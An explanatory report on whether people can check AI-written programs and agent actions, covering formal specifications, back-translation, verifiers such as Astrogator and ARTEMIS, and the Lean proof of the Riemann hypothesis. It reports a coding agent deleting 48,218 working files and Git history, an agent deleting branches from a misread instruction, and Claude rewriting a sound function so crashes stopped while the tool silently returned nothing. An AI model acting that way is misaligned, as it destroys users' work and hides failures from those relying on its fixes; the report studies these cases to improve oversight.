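Researchers often call formal specifications readable because they are shorter than programs. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made such a claim about temporal logic, a family of languages for conditions that must hold over time, and none of them had tested it on people.

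The test had 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each judged 30 specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Otherwise, participants had to say whether it allowed a losing plan or whether no plan could satisfy it. This report calls a specification that allows a losing plan too weak.

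On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50% on average. Participants leaned towards "valid", and most of their judgments were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident.

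Putting the specifications in plain language made no significant difference. They appeared as formulas, as English text with each condition on its own line, or as decision trees. The English version replaced the symbols with words but didn't explain what the conditions implied. Participants still had to imagine a plan that met every condition and lost anyway, just as the reviewers of GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists had to think of the empty list.

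Siu and colleagues did not test whether training helps; everyone received an introduction and practice questions with feedback. People with more experience of formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28). In earlier research they review, years of experience best predicted accuracy among computer scientists trained in the specification language Z, while brief courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In another study, students on a specification course recognized 89% of the symbols in Z but correctly interpreted only 63% of its incomplete operations.

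*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied a related language, linear temporal logic, in four rounds with learners and researchers. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants made many mistakes translating English into logic but did well translating logic into English. People can therefore put a formula into words and still not see what it allows. A description for the shopkeeper should include a consequence, such as "a program that writes to nobody would pass".

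### Comparison and reassurance

The aids that worked best gave people two things they could understand and let them compare the two. People with back-translations said they checked whether the core meaning of the English had survived. People with the tables went back to the blue phrases. Error highlights showed people which Spanish words were suspect but not what those words meant, and one person called the highlights useless for that reason.

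People's opinions of an aid are a poor guide to whether it is useful or only reassuring. Ki and colleagues' participants gave explanations, back-translations and tables the same average helpfulness rating, 4.39 out of 5, although explanations improved accuracy only about half as much as the other two. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that additional information can raise trust just by being there, even when it suggests the system is wrong. The confidence people reported in verifiable literate programming is therefore weak evidence that their programs were correct.

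An aid that invites comparison can still mislead. The tables take their second answer from a back-translation, so if the back-translation corrects an error in the translation, both answers will agree and appear in orange. Oksanen's trained model would have had this effect, because it often turned "should" back into "must".

The clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed used another method, which doesn't need a back-translation. After explaining a treatment, they asked the patient to repeat the plan in their own words. This tests what the patient understood rather than what the interpreter said. The equivalent for software is to run the program on an example and look at the result. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study with TiCoder, programmers chose the correct program far more often after judging two such results than after only reading the code.

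### From Spanish sentences to programs

The experiments on translation probably exaggerate how well a person could judge a program from a description of it. An English sentence contains nearly everything its Spanish version should express, so questions about the sentence will cover most possible errors. A request for software leaves much more unspecified. For example, questions drawn from "Who was my best customer in November?" would not cover a tie. In Yuan and colleagues' study, incomplete requests accounted for 44–47% of the bugs that a reader could have recognized in the document. A table for programs would therefore also need questions drawn from the code, such as "What happens if two customers spent the same?" The request column would be empty for that question, and the shopkeeper could fill it in.

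Programs are also longer. Suppose a program has five faults and a reader has a 69% chance of catching each one, the rate at which people caught faulty sentences with the help of a table. If her chance of catching each fault is independent of the others, she will find all five only about 15% of the time.

Faults are also rarer in practice than in the experiment, where half the translations were faulty. Suppose only 10% were faulty and people judged them as well as they did in the experiment. Without an aid, about 7% of the translations they approved would be faulty. With a table, about 4% would be, but two-thirds of the translations they rejected would be good. People who rarely see a fault may also become less careful, which a 15-minute experiment can't show.

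In other ways programs are easier to judge, because they have an exact meaning and can be run. The experiments may also underestimate users, because nearly all the participants judged a meaning that the researchers had given them. The shopkeeper knows her own business and might see at once that a list is missing a regular customer. Most of the marketing professionals didn't think of holidays while reading about statistical models, even though they knew that holidays affect sales. But a list with a familiar name missing is more likely to remind the shopkeeper of what she knows.

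## When the translation is an action

A program stays the same while the shopkeeper reads a description of it or tries it on a list. When an agent carries out her request directly, she may have nothing to read beforehand, because the agent chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one. The full translation exists only once the work is finished, and by then the agent may have sent letters or deleted files.

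### One request on two machines

Suppose she tells an agent to "delete the old order files", and it runs this command:

`find orders -type f -mtime +365 -delete`

The command deletes every file in the folder `orders` that nobody has changed for more than a year. On the shop's computer it deletes `orders-2024.csv`, as she wanted, but also `prices.csv`, a price list that she still uses and last edited in 2023. On her laptop it deletes nothing, because she copied the folder there last week and the copies have last week's date. In both cases the command runs as written but doesn't do what she wanted.

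Intent can still be defined as a set of acceptable input-output pairs, but for an action, the input is the state of the whole machine beforehand and the output is its state afterwards. Testing the command on the laptop therefore reveals little about what it will do on the shop's computer, which starts in a different state.

*GinSign* (2025) divides the translation of instructions such as "Eventually pick up the package from room A" into three tasks. Lifting finds the words that stand for something in the system, translation builds a logical formula around them, and grounding ties them to the system's actual objects and actions. An agent can get the first two right and still delete the price list because it grounded "old" in the date of the last change.

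### Two ways to lose files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted more than 48,000 working files (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something," 2026) gives the details. The developer had told the agent to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the working environment. The agent also deleted the stored versions that Git, a system for tracking changes, would have needed to restore them.

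The request was explicit about the originals, and clearing out the test copy was consistent with it. The meaning was lost when the command ran, because "the test copy" on that disk led to the original files. Better wording would probably not have helped unless the developer had mentioned the pointers.

Anthropic has described a case in which the error came earlier, when the agent interpreted the instruction. Its internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared codebase, "from a misinterpreted instruction". A user could have caught this mistake by reading a plan, whereas a plan to "clear the test copy" would have looked fine.

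### Confirming a query in near-English

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, try to check actions before they happen. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure many computers from one. The administrator's own computer is the "controller", and the computers it configures are "remote". The full design has six steps:

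1. The user describes a task in English, such as moving a file to another folder.
2. The system turns the description into a formal query, for example `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`.
3. The user reads the query and confirms that it expresses the intent.
4. A language model writes an Ansible program from the English description.
5. A verifier works out what the query and the program would each do, without running either. It uses placeholders for facts it doesn't know about the machine, and where the result depends on whether a file exists, it follows both possibilities.
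6. The verifier accepts the program if it makes every change the query requires. If the program also does something else, or relies on a condition the query doesn't mention, the verifier lists this for the user to approve.

The fifth step deals with part of the two-machine problem, because the verifier considers many possible machines at once. A hand-built collection of facts supplies technical details, so a user can ask to install the Python package "numpy" without knowing that Debian, a version of Linux, calls it `python3-numpy`.

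Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 21 tasks. Six models each wrote ten programs per task, 1,260 in all, and tests on virtual machines showed that 334 were correct. The verifier accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Correct programs made up 27% of those written and 80% of those accepted. Most of the models were small, and current models would make fewer mistakes.

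Of the 70 incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, 49 were for one task, copying a file from one place to another. The researchers wanted the file copied within the remote machine, but the models copied it from the controller. All six models had made the same choice when given a similar request, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the misreading. The verifier accepted the programs because the result would be right if the controller held an identical file. It listed that assumption, but the tests skipped the user's final check and accepted every program that met its query.

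Another four of the 70 programs could destroy data. The task was to create a file if it did not already exist, but these programs overwrote the file if it did. The query didn't forbid overwriting, so the verifier accepted this as additional behavior. The verifier also wrongly rejected programs. In a task to set a system-wide variable, it rejected 22 of 27 correct programs because it checked for `LC_ALL=C` and didn't match the equivalent `LC_ALL="C"`.

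The researchers wrote all the queries themselves and tested none of them on users, so the results don't show whether people would notice a wrong query. A user doesn't need to know Ansible or package names, but she must understand the difference between "remote" and "controller" and judge whether an assumption such as "this user account already exists" is true of her machines. Plain wording may not be enough to help her do this, since it made no significant difference in Siu and colleagues' study of robot plans.

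### Rules about the order of events

Astrogator compares the machine's state before and after, but some requests are about what happens in between. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), for example, a user instructs that a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. Temporal logic can express this with a few operators. `G` means that a condition holds at every moment, `F` that it holds at some moment, `X` that it holds at the next step, and `A U B` that A holds until B does. The system first translated the instruction with `F`, which would allow the blind to close for an instant and open again. In the back-translation, the blind was closed "at some point" in that time. The user objected, and the system used `G` in its second attempt.

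Small differences of this kind are easy to miss. If the shopkeeper says "don't delete the customer file until you've backed it up", the obvious formula is `(not delete) U backup`. But `U` also requires that the backup eventually happens, so an agent that did nothing would violate the formula but not her request.

The best recent translators make few such mistakes on well-written technical text. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) reports correct formulas for 67 of 76 requirements. In its system, a language model fits each requirement to a template, and fixed rules then produce the formula.

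*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), an earlier tool, shows each phrase of the request next to its piece of the formula, so the user can correct the translation phrase by phrase. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the model's formula required b exactly two steps later, while the expert who wrote the sentence meant at once or one step later. Changing that one piece corrected the whole formula. Of 36 sentences that experts had deliberately made difficult, the tool translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after the researchers edited the pieces. However, a user has to be able to read logic to make these edits.

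Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, ask about example sequences of events instead. One of the requirements they use is that an aircraft's autopilot "shall latch" a pull-up when sensor readings exceed their limits. Their system, ARTEMIS, handles it as follows:

1. A language model splits the requirement into parts and writes several candidate readings of each in a restricted form of English that has an exact translation into logic.
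2. The user confirms that the parts leave nothing out.
3. For each part, the system looks for a short sequence of events that about half the candidates allow, and the user accepts or rejects it. This is a distinguishing input made of events.
4. The system discards the candidates that disagree with the user and repeats the third step until one remains.

The phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup" had nine candidate readings, including that the pull-up happens immediately, at the next step, or eventually. To narrow these down, the user can be asked whether she accepts a sequence with no pull-up at first and one at the next step. Accepting it rules out "immediately", while rejecting it rules out the other two. Three such questions were enough to choose among the nine.

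Across 218 real requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 sequences. An older tool, which compares candidates two at a time, needed up to 93. But a program simulated the user, and it never made a mistake because it answered from an expert's specification. The researchers also added the experts' specifications to the candidates, so that a right answer was always available. On its own, the model failed to produce a right answer for 14% of the requirements in up to 1,000 attempts. For those, a user would end up with a wrong formula however carefully she answered the questions. GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable specification within ten attempts for 38% of the longer robot requirements, and the methods the researchers compared it with produced none.

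### Testing an action before it runs

A rule can also guard an agent while it works. In Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, the agent operates a phone by tapping and typing. One instruction is to reserve restaurant R before 7 p.m., and to do nothing if no table is available. A language model turns it into rules, one of which is, in simplified notation:

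`name = "R" and date = today and time < 19:00 and available → reserve`

The system checks the rules by back-translation. Then, each time the agent proposes an action, code inside the app reports what the action would change, and the system tests that change against the rules. If the agent has selected restaurant S, it gets a warning. If the agent tries to reserve a table while any condition is unmet, the system blocks the action.

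The rule can still be a misreading of the instruction. It includes "today", which isn't in the instruction, and a table at eleven in the morning would satisfy it.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 apps. They had altered a detail in half of the instructions so that a recorded series of actions no longer matched, for instance by changing "top-selling" books to "newly released" ones. The system performed best when it could reuse rules from earlier successes, missing 0.7% of the mismatches and wrongly flagging 2.7% of the correct recordings. The agent completed 10 of 25 long tasks alone and 23 with feedback from this version of the system. Comments from a language model that reviewed each action did not help it complete any of the tasks it had failed.

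Real failures may be harder to catch than a swapped detail. App developers must define what the rules can refer to. The researchers labelled the screens by hand because the test apps' code wasn't public. The system also relies on the agent to mark an action as critical. If the agent doesn't, it can ignore the warning, repeat the action and carry it out.

Some effects can't be predicted, so other systems check afterwards. *Coati* (2026) describes a phone agent that examines the screen after every action, because a success message from Android means only that the phone accepted the command. If the final check can't run, the agent reports the task as unverified. An agent that checks afterwards can correct a mistyped address, but it can't recall a sent message or a payment.

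### Plans, dry runs and lists of changes

Most computer commands come without code that reports their effects in advance. Users of coding agents rely on simpler checks, which work like back-translations of an action. Before or after the agent deletes the old order files, the shopkeeper might see one of these:

| Check | What she sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "I will delete order files more than a year old" | Which files the words select on this machine |
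| Dry run, which goes through the steps without making changes | "Would delete `orders-2024.csv` and `prices.csv`" | Effects it can't simulate, and anything that changes before the real run |
| List of changes | "Deleted `orders-2024.csv` and `prices.csv`" | Effects it doesn't track, such as emails |

The plan is best for catching a wrong interpretation, because it is short and uses her own terms. Only the dry run shows her the price list in time to save it. A list of changes records what happened, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion unless the agent has been working on a copy. A dry run becomes less reliable as a task gets longer, because an agent that chooses each step based on the previous result may choose differently when the results are real.

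Even a dry run might not have saved the developer's 48,218 files. If it had listed them by the path the agent followed, each path would have begun with the test folder's name, and a person is unlikely to read a list of 55,550 files. The total might have been more useful, because someone who expected to delete about 7,300 files would have had a reason to stop.

### Approving by habit

All of this assumes that people read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

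Hyrax reports a more telling test from Anthropic's data. People blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approving had become a habit. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

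Users reject 39% of plans, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully. They may also reject a plan because they have thought of something to add, so the figure doesn't measure how many misreadings they catch. Still, with a plan, users make one decision about the whole task, described in words they know, while with permission requests they decide on one command at a time.

A classifier that looks for dangerous commands can't be relied on to protect the price list, because the shopkeeper did ask for files in that folder to be deleted.

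## When a person cannot tell without reading the target language

The shopkeeper can't read Python, so she has to judge a program by other evidence, such as its outputs, a description in English or a report that all tests passed. A simple argument sets a limit on what she can learn this way:

1. She decides whether to accept a program from this evidence alone.
2. A faithful program and an unfaithful one can produce the same evidence.
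3. When they do, any rule she follows will treat them alike.

She must therefore either accept the unfaithful program or reject the faithful one. Deciding at random doesn't help. If she accepts with probability a on this evidence, she wrongly accepts the unfaithful program with probability a and wrongly rejects the faithful one with probability 1 − a, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

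Suppose she wants each customer number once and receives one of these programs:

`list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`

`list(dict.fromkeys(numbers[:10000]))`

The line with `[:10000]` reads only the first 10,000 orders, a limit that a programmer might set while testing and forget to remove. If the shop gets 1,000 orders a month, both programs give the same result on each month's orders and on any test list she is likely to type. But on a whole year's orders, the limited version leaves out everyone who first ordered in November or December.

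Despite this argument, she may be able to tell the two apart by finding evidence on which they differ. A test with 12,000 orders could reveal the limit, as could a careful description or a failed attempt to prove that every number in the input appears in the output. But some other faulty program might pass that test. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) states the general problem for Mealy machines, a simple model of programs with memory. For any finite set of tests, one can build a machine that gives the expected output on every test but behaves differently elsewhere.

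People who can read code also rely on evidence that would look the same whether the code was right or wrong. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a developer whose copy of Vendetect, a code plagiarism detector, kept crashing. Claude attributed the crashes to a complicated function and rewrote it. The crashes stopped, as they would have after a correct repair, but Vendetect now returned nothing, which a new user could easily have taken to mean that nobody had copied anything. Vendetect's author noticed the problem and found that the tool's tests were failing. The original function had been fine, and the crashes came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

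### How many examples are enough

Examples can show whether a program does what the person intended if the program must belong to a known class. Suppose orders at or above a certain price qualify for free delivery, and the program can only compare the price with a fixed threshold. If delivery is charged on an order of €49.99 but free on one of €50.00, those two examples identify the threshold. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses a threshold to show how much well-chosen examples can achieve. Two examples are enough here because prices are in whole cents. If a price could be any fraction, no finite number of examples would be enough, as Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) note in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, because another threshold would always fit between any two prices.

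Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined a general measure, the teaching dimension. Let C be a set of possible rules. For each rule c in C, find the smallest set of examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (fewest examples that single out c)

These examples were meant for teaching a learner, but they can also test a program. If we know that a program follows some rule in C but not which one, a set of examples that singles out the intended rule will also show whether the program follows it. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) makes this connection explicit.

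Suppose the shop records ten yes/no facts about each customer, including whether they ordered in November and whether they ordered in December. The shopkeeper wants to write to those who did both. Consider all the rules that require some facts to be "yes", require others to be "no" and ignore the rest. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them, and four invented customers are enough to single out hers:

- Ana ordered in both months and has "yes" for the other eight facts. She gets a letter.
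- Ben ordered in both months and has "no" for the other eight. He gets a letter.
- Carla ordered only in November. She gets no letter.
- David ordered only in December. He gets no letter.

Ana and Ben show that the other eight facts don't matter, and Carla and David show that both months matter. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the number of examples needed as min(r + 2, n + 1), where n is the number of facts and r is the number that matter. Here r is 2, so four examples are needed.

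The four examples are no longer enough if the program might follow her rule with one exception, even though the rule she wants is the same. Ten yes/no facts describe 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of customer, and the program could treat any one of them wrongly. Each example rules out an exception for only one kind, so she would have to check all 1,024.

Goldman and Kearns prove this result for a simpler class, which contains the rule "always yes" and, for each input, a rule that returns yes for every input except that one. Confirming "always yes" takes every input, because any input left out could be the exception. If "always yes" is removed, a single example identifies any of the remaining rules, because the learner already knows that there is an exception and only needs to see it.

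Moran and colleagues discuss a more generous measure, which lets the learner assume that the teacher would have pointed out any exception. Because this assumption rules out the other rules, the learner needs no examples to identify "always yes". The assumption is reasonable for a helpful teacher who knows the rule, but not for a program, because the person or model that wrote it may not know about the exception either.

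Restricting the target language can therefore help more than adding tests. If the shopkeeper chooses her conditions from a menu in the shop's software, the program must be one of the 59,049 simple rules, and her four examples are conclusive. A language model that writes Python could produce one of those rules, or add an exception that her four examples don't test. Even with a restricted language, choosing the examples can be difficult. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) shows that identifying a program with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

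### When she can tell

The simplest case is a program with few inputs. If delivery charges depend on three zones and four weight classes, the shopkeeper can have the program print all 12 charges and check them against her price list. She must also know that nothing else affects the charge. If it also depends on the date or on earlier orders, the 12 printed charges don't cover every case. Tests can still cover a machine with memory, but only if someone can put an upper limit on its number of internal states, as *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* explains.

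She also doesn't need to understand the program if she only needs one result and can inspect all of it. For a mailing list based on 40 orders, she can check the orders one by one, and it doesn't matter how the program would handle 12,000. Some results are much easier to check than to produce, such as a staff rota in which nobody works two shifts at once. But she has to compare the result with the input, because she can't tell who is missing from a list of 35 plausible names by reading the list alone.

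Otherwise the shopkeeper can ask someone who reads Python and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the AI system. She should tell that person what the list is for, because someone who sees only the words "remove the duplicates" may well misread them in the same way.

### What stays hidden

Even a short translation can behave differently from the original on a rare input. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three wrote `return n + 1`, which looks the same as the original. But C usually stores such a number in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that value gives 2,147,483,648 in Python, whereas in C the result is undefined, and the program may return a negative number or crash. The difference affects one input in about 4.3 billion, so random tests would almost certainly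 miss it, and comparing the three translations wouldn't reveal it. Whether it matters depends on whether the original programmer relied on what a particular compiler did with that number, which a reader can't tell from the C code.

Other faults don't appear in the output. A program could return the correct mailing list and also send the customer file to a stranger. Checking more examples won't help, because every list will be correct. The shopkeeper needs a different kind of evidence, such as a record of the program's network connections. Even then, she may miss a program that sends the file only on certain days. It's safer to always run the program on a system that blocks network connections, so that she doesn't have to find out whether it would try to send the file.

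A requirement that nobody stated can stay hidden even from someone who reads the code. Suppose some customers have asked the shop not to write to them. If the shopkeeper forgot to mention this, the specification, the program and the tests will all omit it and still be consistent with one another. She might notice the mistake if she recognizes one of those customers' names on the list. A programmer who read the code would be no more likely to notice, because each line does what she asked for. A conversation with her about the shop might reveal the missing requirement.

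Finally, the program and its checks can rest on the same misreading. If both the translator and the checker count cancelled orders as orders, the checker will approve the program just as it would approve a faithful one.

### A long proof with a short statement

Between these extremes, a person may need to read a little of the target language while a computer checks the rest. One example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read by the next day, when the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

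They didn't need to, because the claim itself is short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, a visual guide to the proof, shows that two files contain everything the proof claims and the other 175,185 only support them. The Riemann hypothesis has its own definition in Mathlib, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It takes about two lines and applies to every complex number s:

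| In Lean | In English |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | If s is a zero of the Riemann zeta function, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

Small details can change the meaning of such a statement. In Lean the natural numbers, ℕ, start at 0, which is why the definition has n + 1 instead of n. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of an error this can cause. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A version that allows any a, b and c in ℕ looks right and compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

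A mistranslation that makes a statement false tends to get noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean if Lean works properly. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof can succeed. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have thought so.

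The post on Xena proposes four questions to ask about such a proof. Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Is the statement right? Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's definition.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof's theorem was the same. Otherwise, the 17 million lines could have given "zeta function" an easier meaning.
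4. Is the proof valid? Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They read an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Only the first question required people to read Lean and judge what it meant, and they had done this before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had published the formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's proof. The two lines have the intended meaning only if Mathlib also defines the zeta function correctly. Loeffler and Stoll had used their definitions to prove a known theorem about prime numbers, which a serious mistake would probably have prevented. Mathlib also has over 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales,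 2026).

The checkers can have faults too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that several turned up in Lean and its checkers. Using many checkers helps as long as they don't share a fault. Breitner had written a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics. That checker accepted the proof in question.

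Rubinstein repeated much of this work at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein's page explains why the formal statements express the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization of it. Rubinstein also scanned the files for unproved assumptions and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker then found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems use.

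On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines. Because it proved exactly the same statements, nobody had to validate them again. Rubinstein only had to repeat the machine checks, and the new proof passed. People's understanding of the proof lagged far behind this checking. By 22 November, Rubinstein's explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

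A theorem's statement isn't always this easy to check. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. An AI-generated proof about finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that those definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, since a careless mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

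### Why most software has no such statement

Mathematicians have long agreed on what a zero of the zeta function is, but no library contains an agreed definition of "customer", "old file" or "duplicate", so the shopkeeper would have to write her own. Each behaviour adds more to define, such as how the program should handle refunds, ties and the end of the month. A complete statement of what an ordinary business program should do could be nearly as long as the program.

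People also want different things from proofs and programs. Mathematicians can accept any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing which one they have, because every valid proof establishes the same fact. But two programs that meet the same specification can still treat customers differently wherever the specification leaves something open.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, try to remove this difference. In their language, a person writes only a specification, and a language model writes the program and proves that it is correct. The model must also prove that the specification never allows two different outputs. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input and q(x, o) means that the specification allows output o for it, the condition is:

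pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) → o₁ = o₂

Another proof must show that every valid input has at least one allowed output. A specification for finding the largest number in a non-empty list needs two lines, one requiring the answer to be in the list and one requiring that no number in the list be larger. Only one answer meets both requirements, so a person can know what the code returns without reading it.

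This condition would have exposed GPT-4's faulty specification for the common elements of two lists, without any tests. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], that specification allows both [4,5] and the empty list. The repaired specification would also fail the condition, because it allows both [4,5] and [5,4], so the shopkeeper would have to choose an order even if she didn't care about it. Both readings of "remove duplicates" can be specified so that each list has exactly one result, so a proof that the condition holds can't show that she got the reading she wanted.

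Somebody still has to read the specification. Henniger and colleagues made it look like ordinary code so that people who don't know logic can skim it, but they admit this can mislead. An `if` without an `else` allows any output when the condition is false, whereas a programmer might expect it to mean "otherwise do nothing". They also warn that the specification doesn't control how long the program takes, and that a fault in the verifier would let the model's mistakes through without anyone reading them.

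### Nobody reads compiled code either

People who think that programmers will soon stop reading code often compare language models to compilers, whose machine code hardly anyone reads. Forty years ago, some programmers resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly language. At a conference in late 2025, several people dismissed today's doubts as the same reaction, according to Trail of Bits.

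The important difference between a compiler and a language model is that a request has no agreed definition to hold the model to. If a Java program doesn't behave as the language's 892-page specification requires, someone can report a bug and fix it. A common reply is instead that a compiler gives the same result every time and a language model doesn't. The blog post *But LLMs are not deterministic!* answers that engineers have always built things from unreliable parts. Another post, *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, argues more convincingly that repeatability doesn't matter here, because a compiler that chose at random between equally good instructions would be just as useful, and a model that always gave the same answer would repeat its misreadings.

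But people also rely on translators between human languages, for whom no such document exists. A company may sign a contract in Japanese although none of its managers can read it. They trust the translator, who has a good track record with clients who could read both languages and has something to lose by making mistakes. They still can't be sure that this particular contract was translated correctly, but a track record shows how often a translator's work is faulty, which can make it reasonable to accept a translation without being able to check it.

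Compilers have excellent records because many people use the same one, so a fault that affects one program will often show up in others. Coding agents don't yet have a comparable record. In Li and colleagues' test with freelance jobs, the best model's software passed every test on only 67% of the tasks, even though the model could question the client. Such results also count only the faults that the tests caught. As with random tests, a trusted reader would have to check about 300 of an agent's programs for the shop, and find nothing wrong, to show that probably fewer than 1% are unfaithful. The reader might have to start again after an update to the model, because the record may not carry over to the new version.

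Nobody had to rely on Claude's record for the Riemann hypothesis, because the claim had a defined meaning and anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks. A request in English to a coding agent has no defined meaning, and the agent has nothing to lose. The company that sells it, or a programmer who signs off on the code, can accept responsibility instead. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it helps the shopkeeper only if somebody discovers the fault. If her program stops after 10,000 orders, the customers it leaves out are unlikely to complain, because they don't know they should have received a letter.
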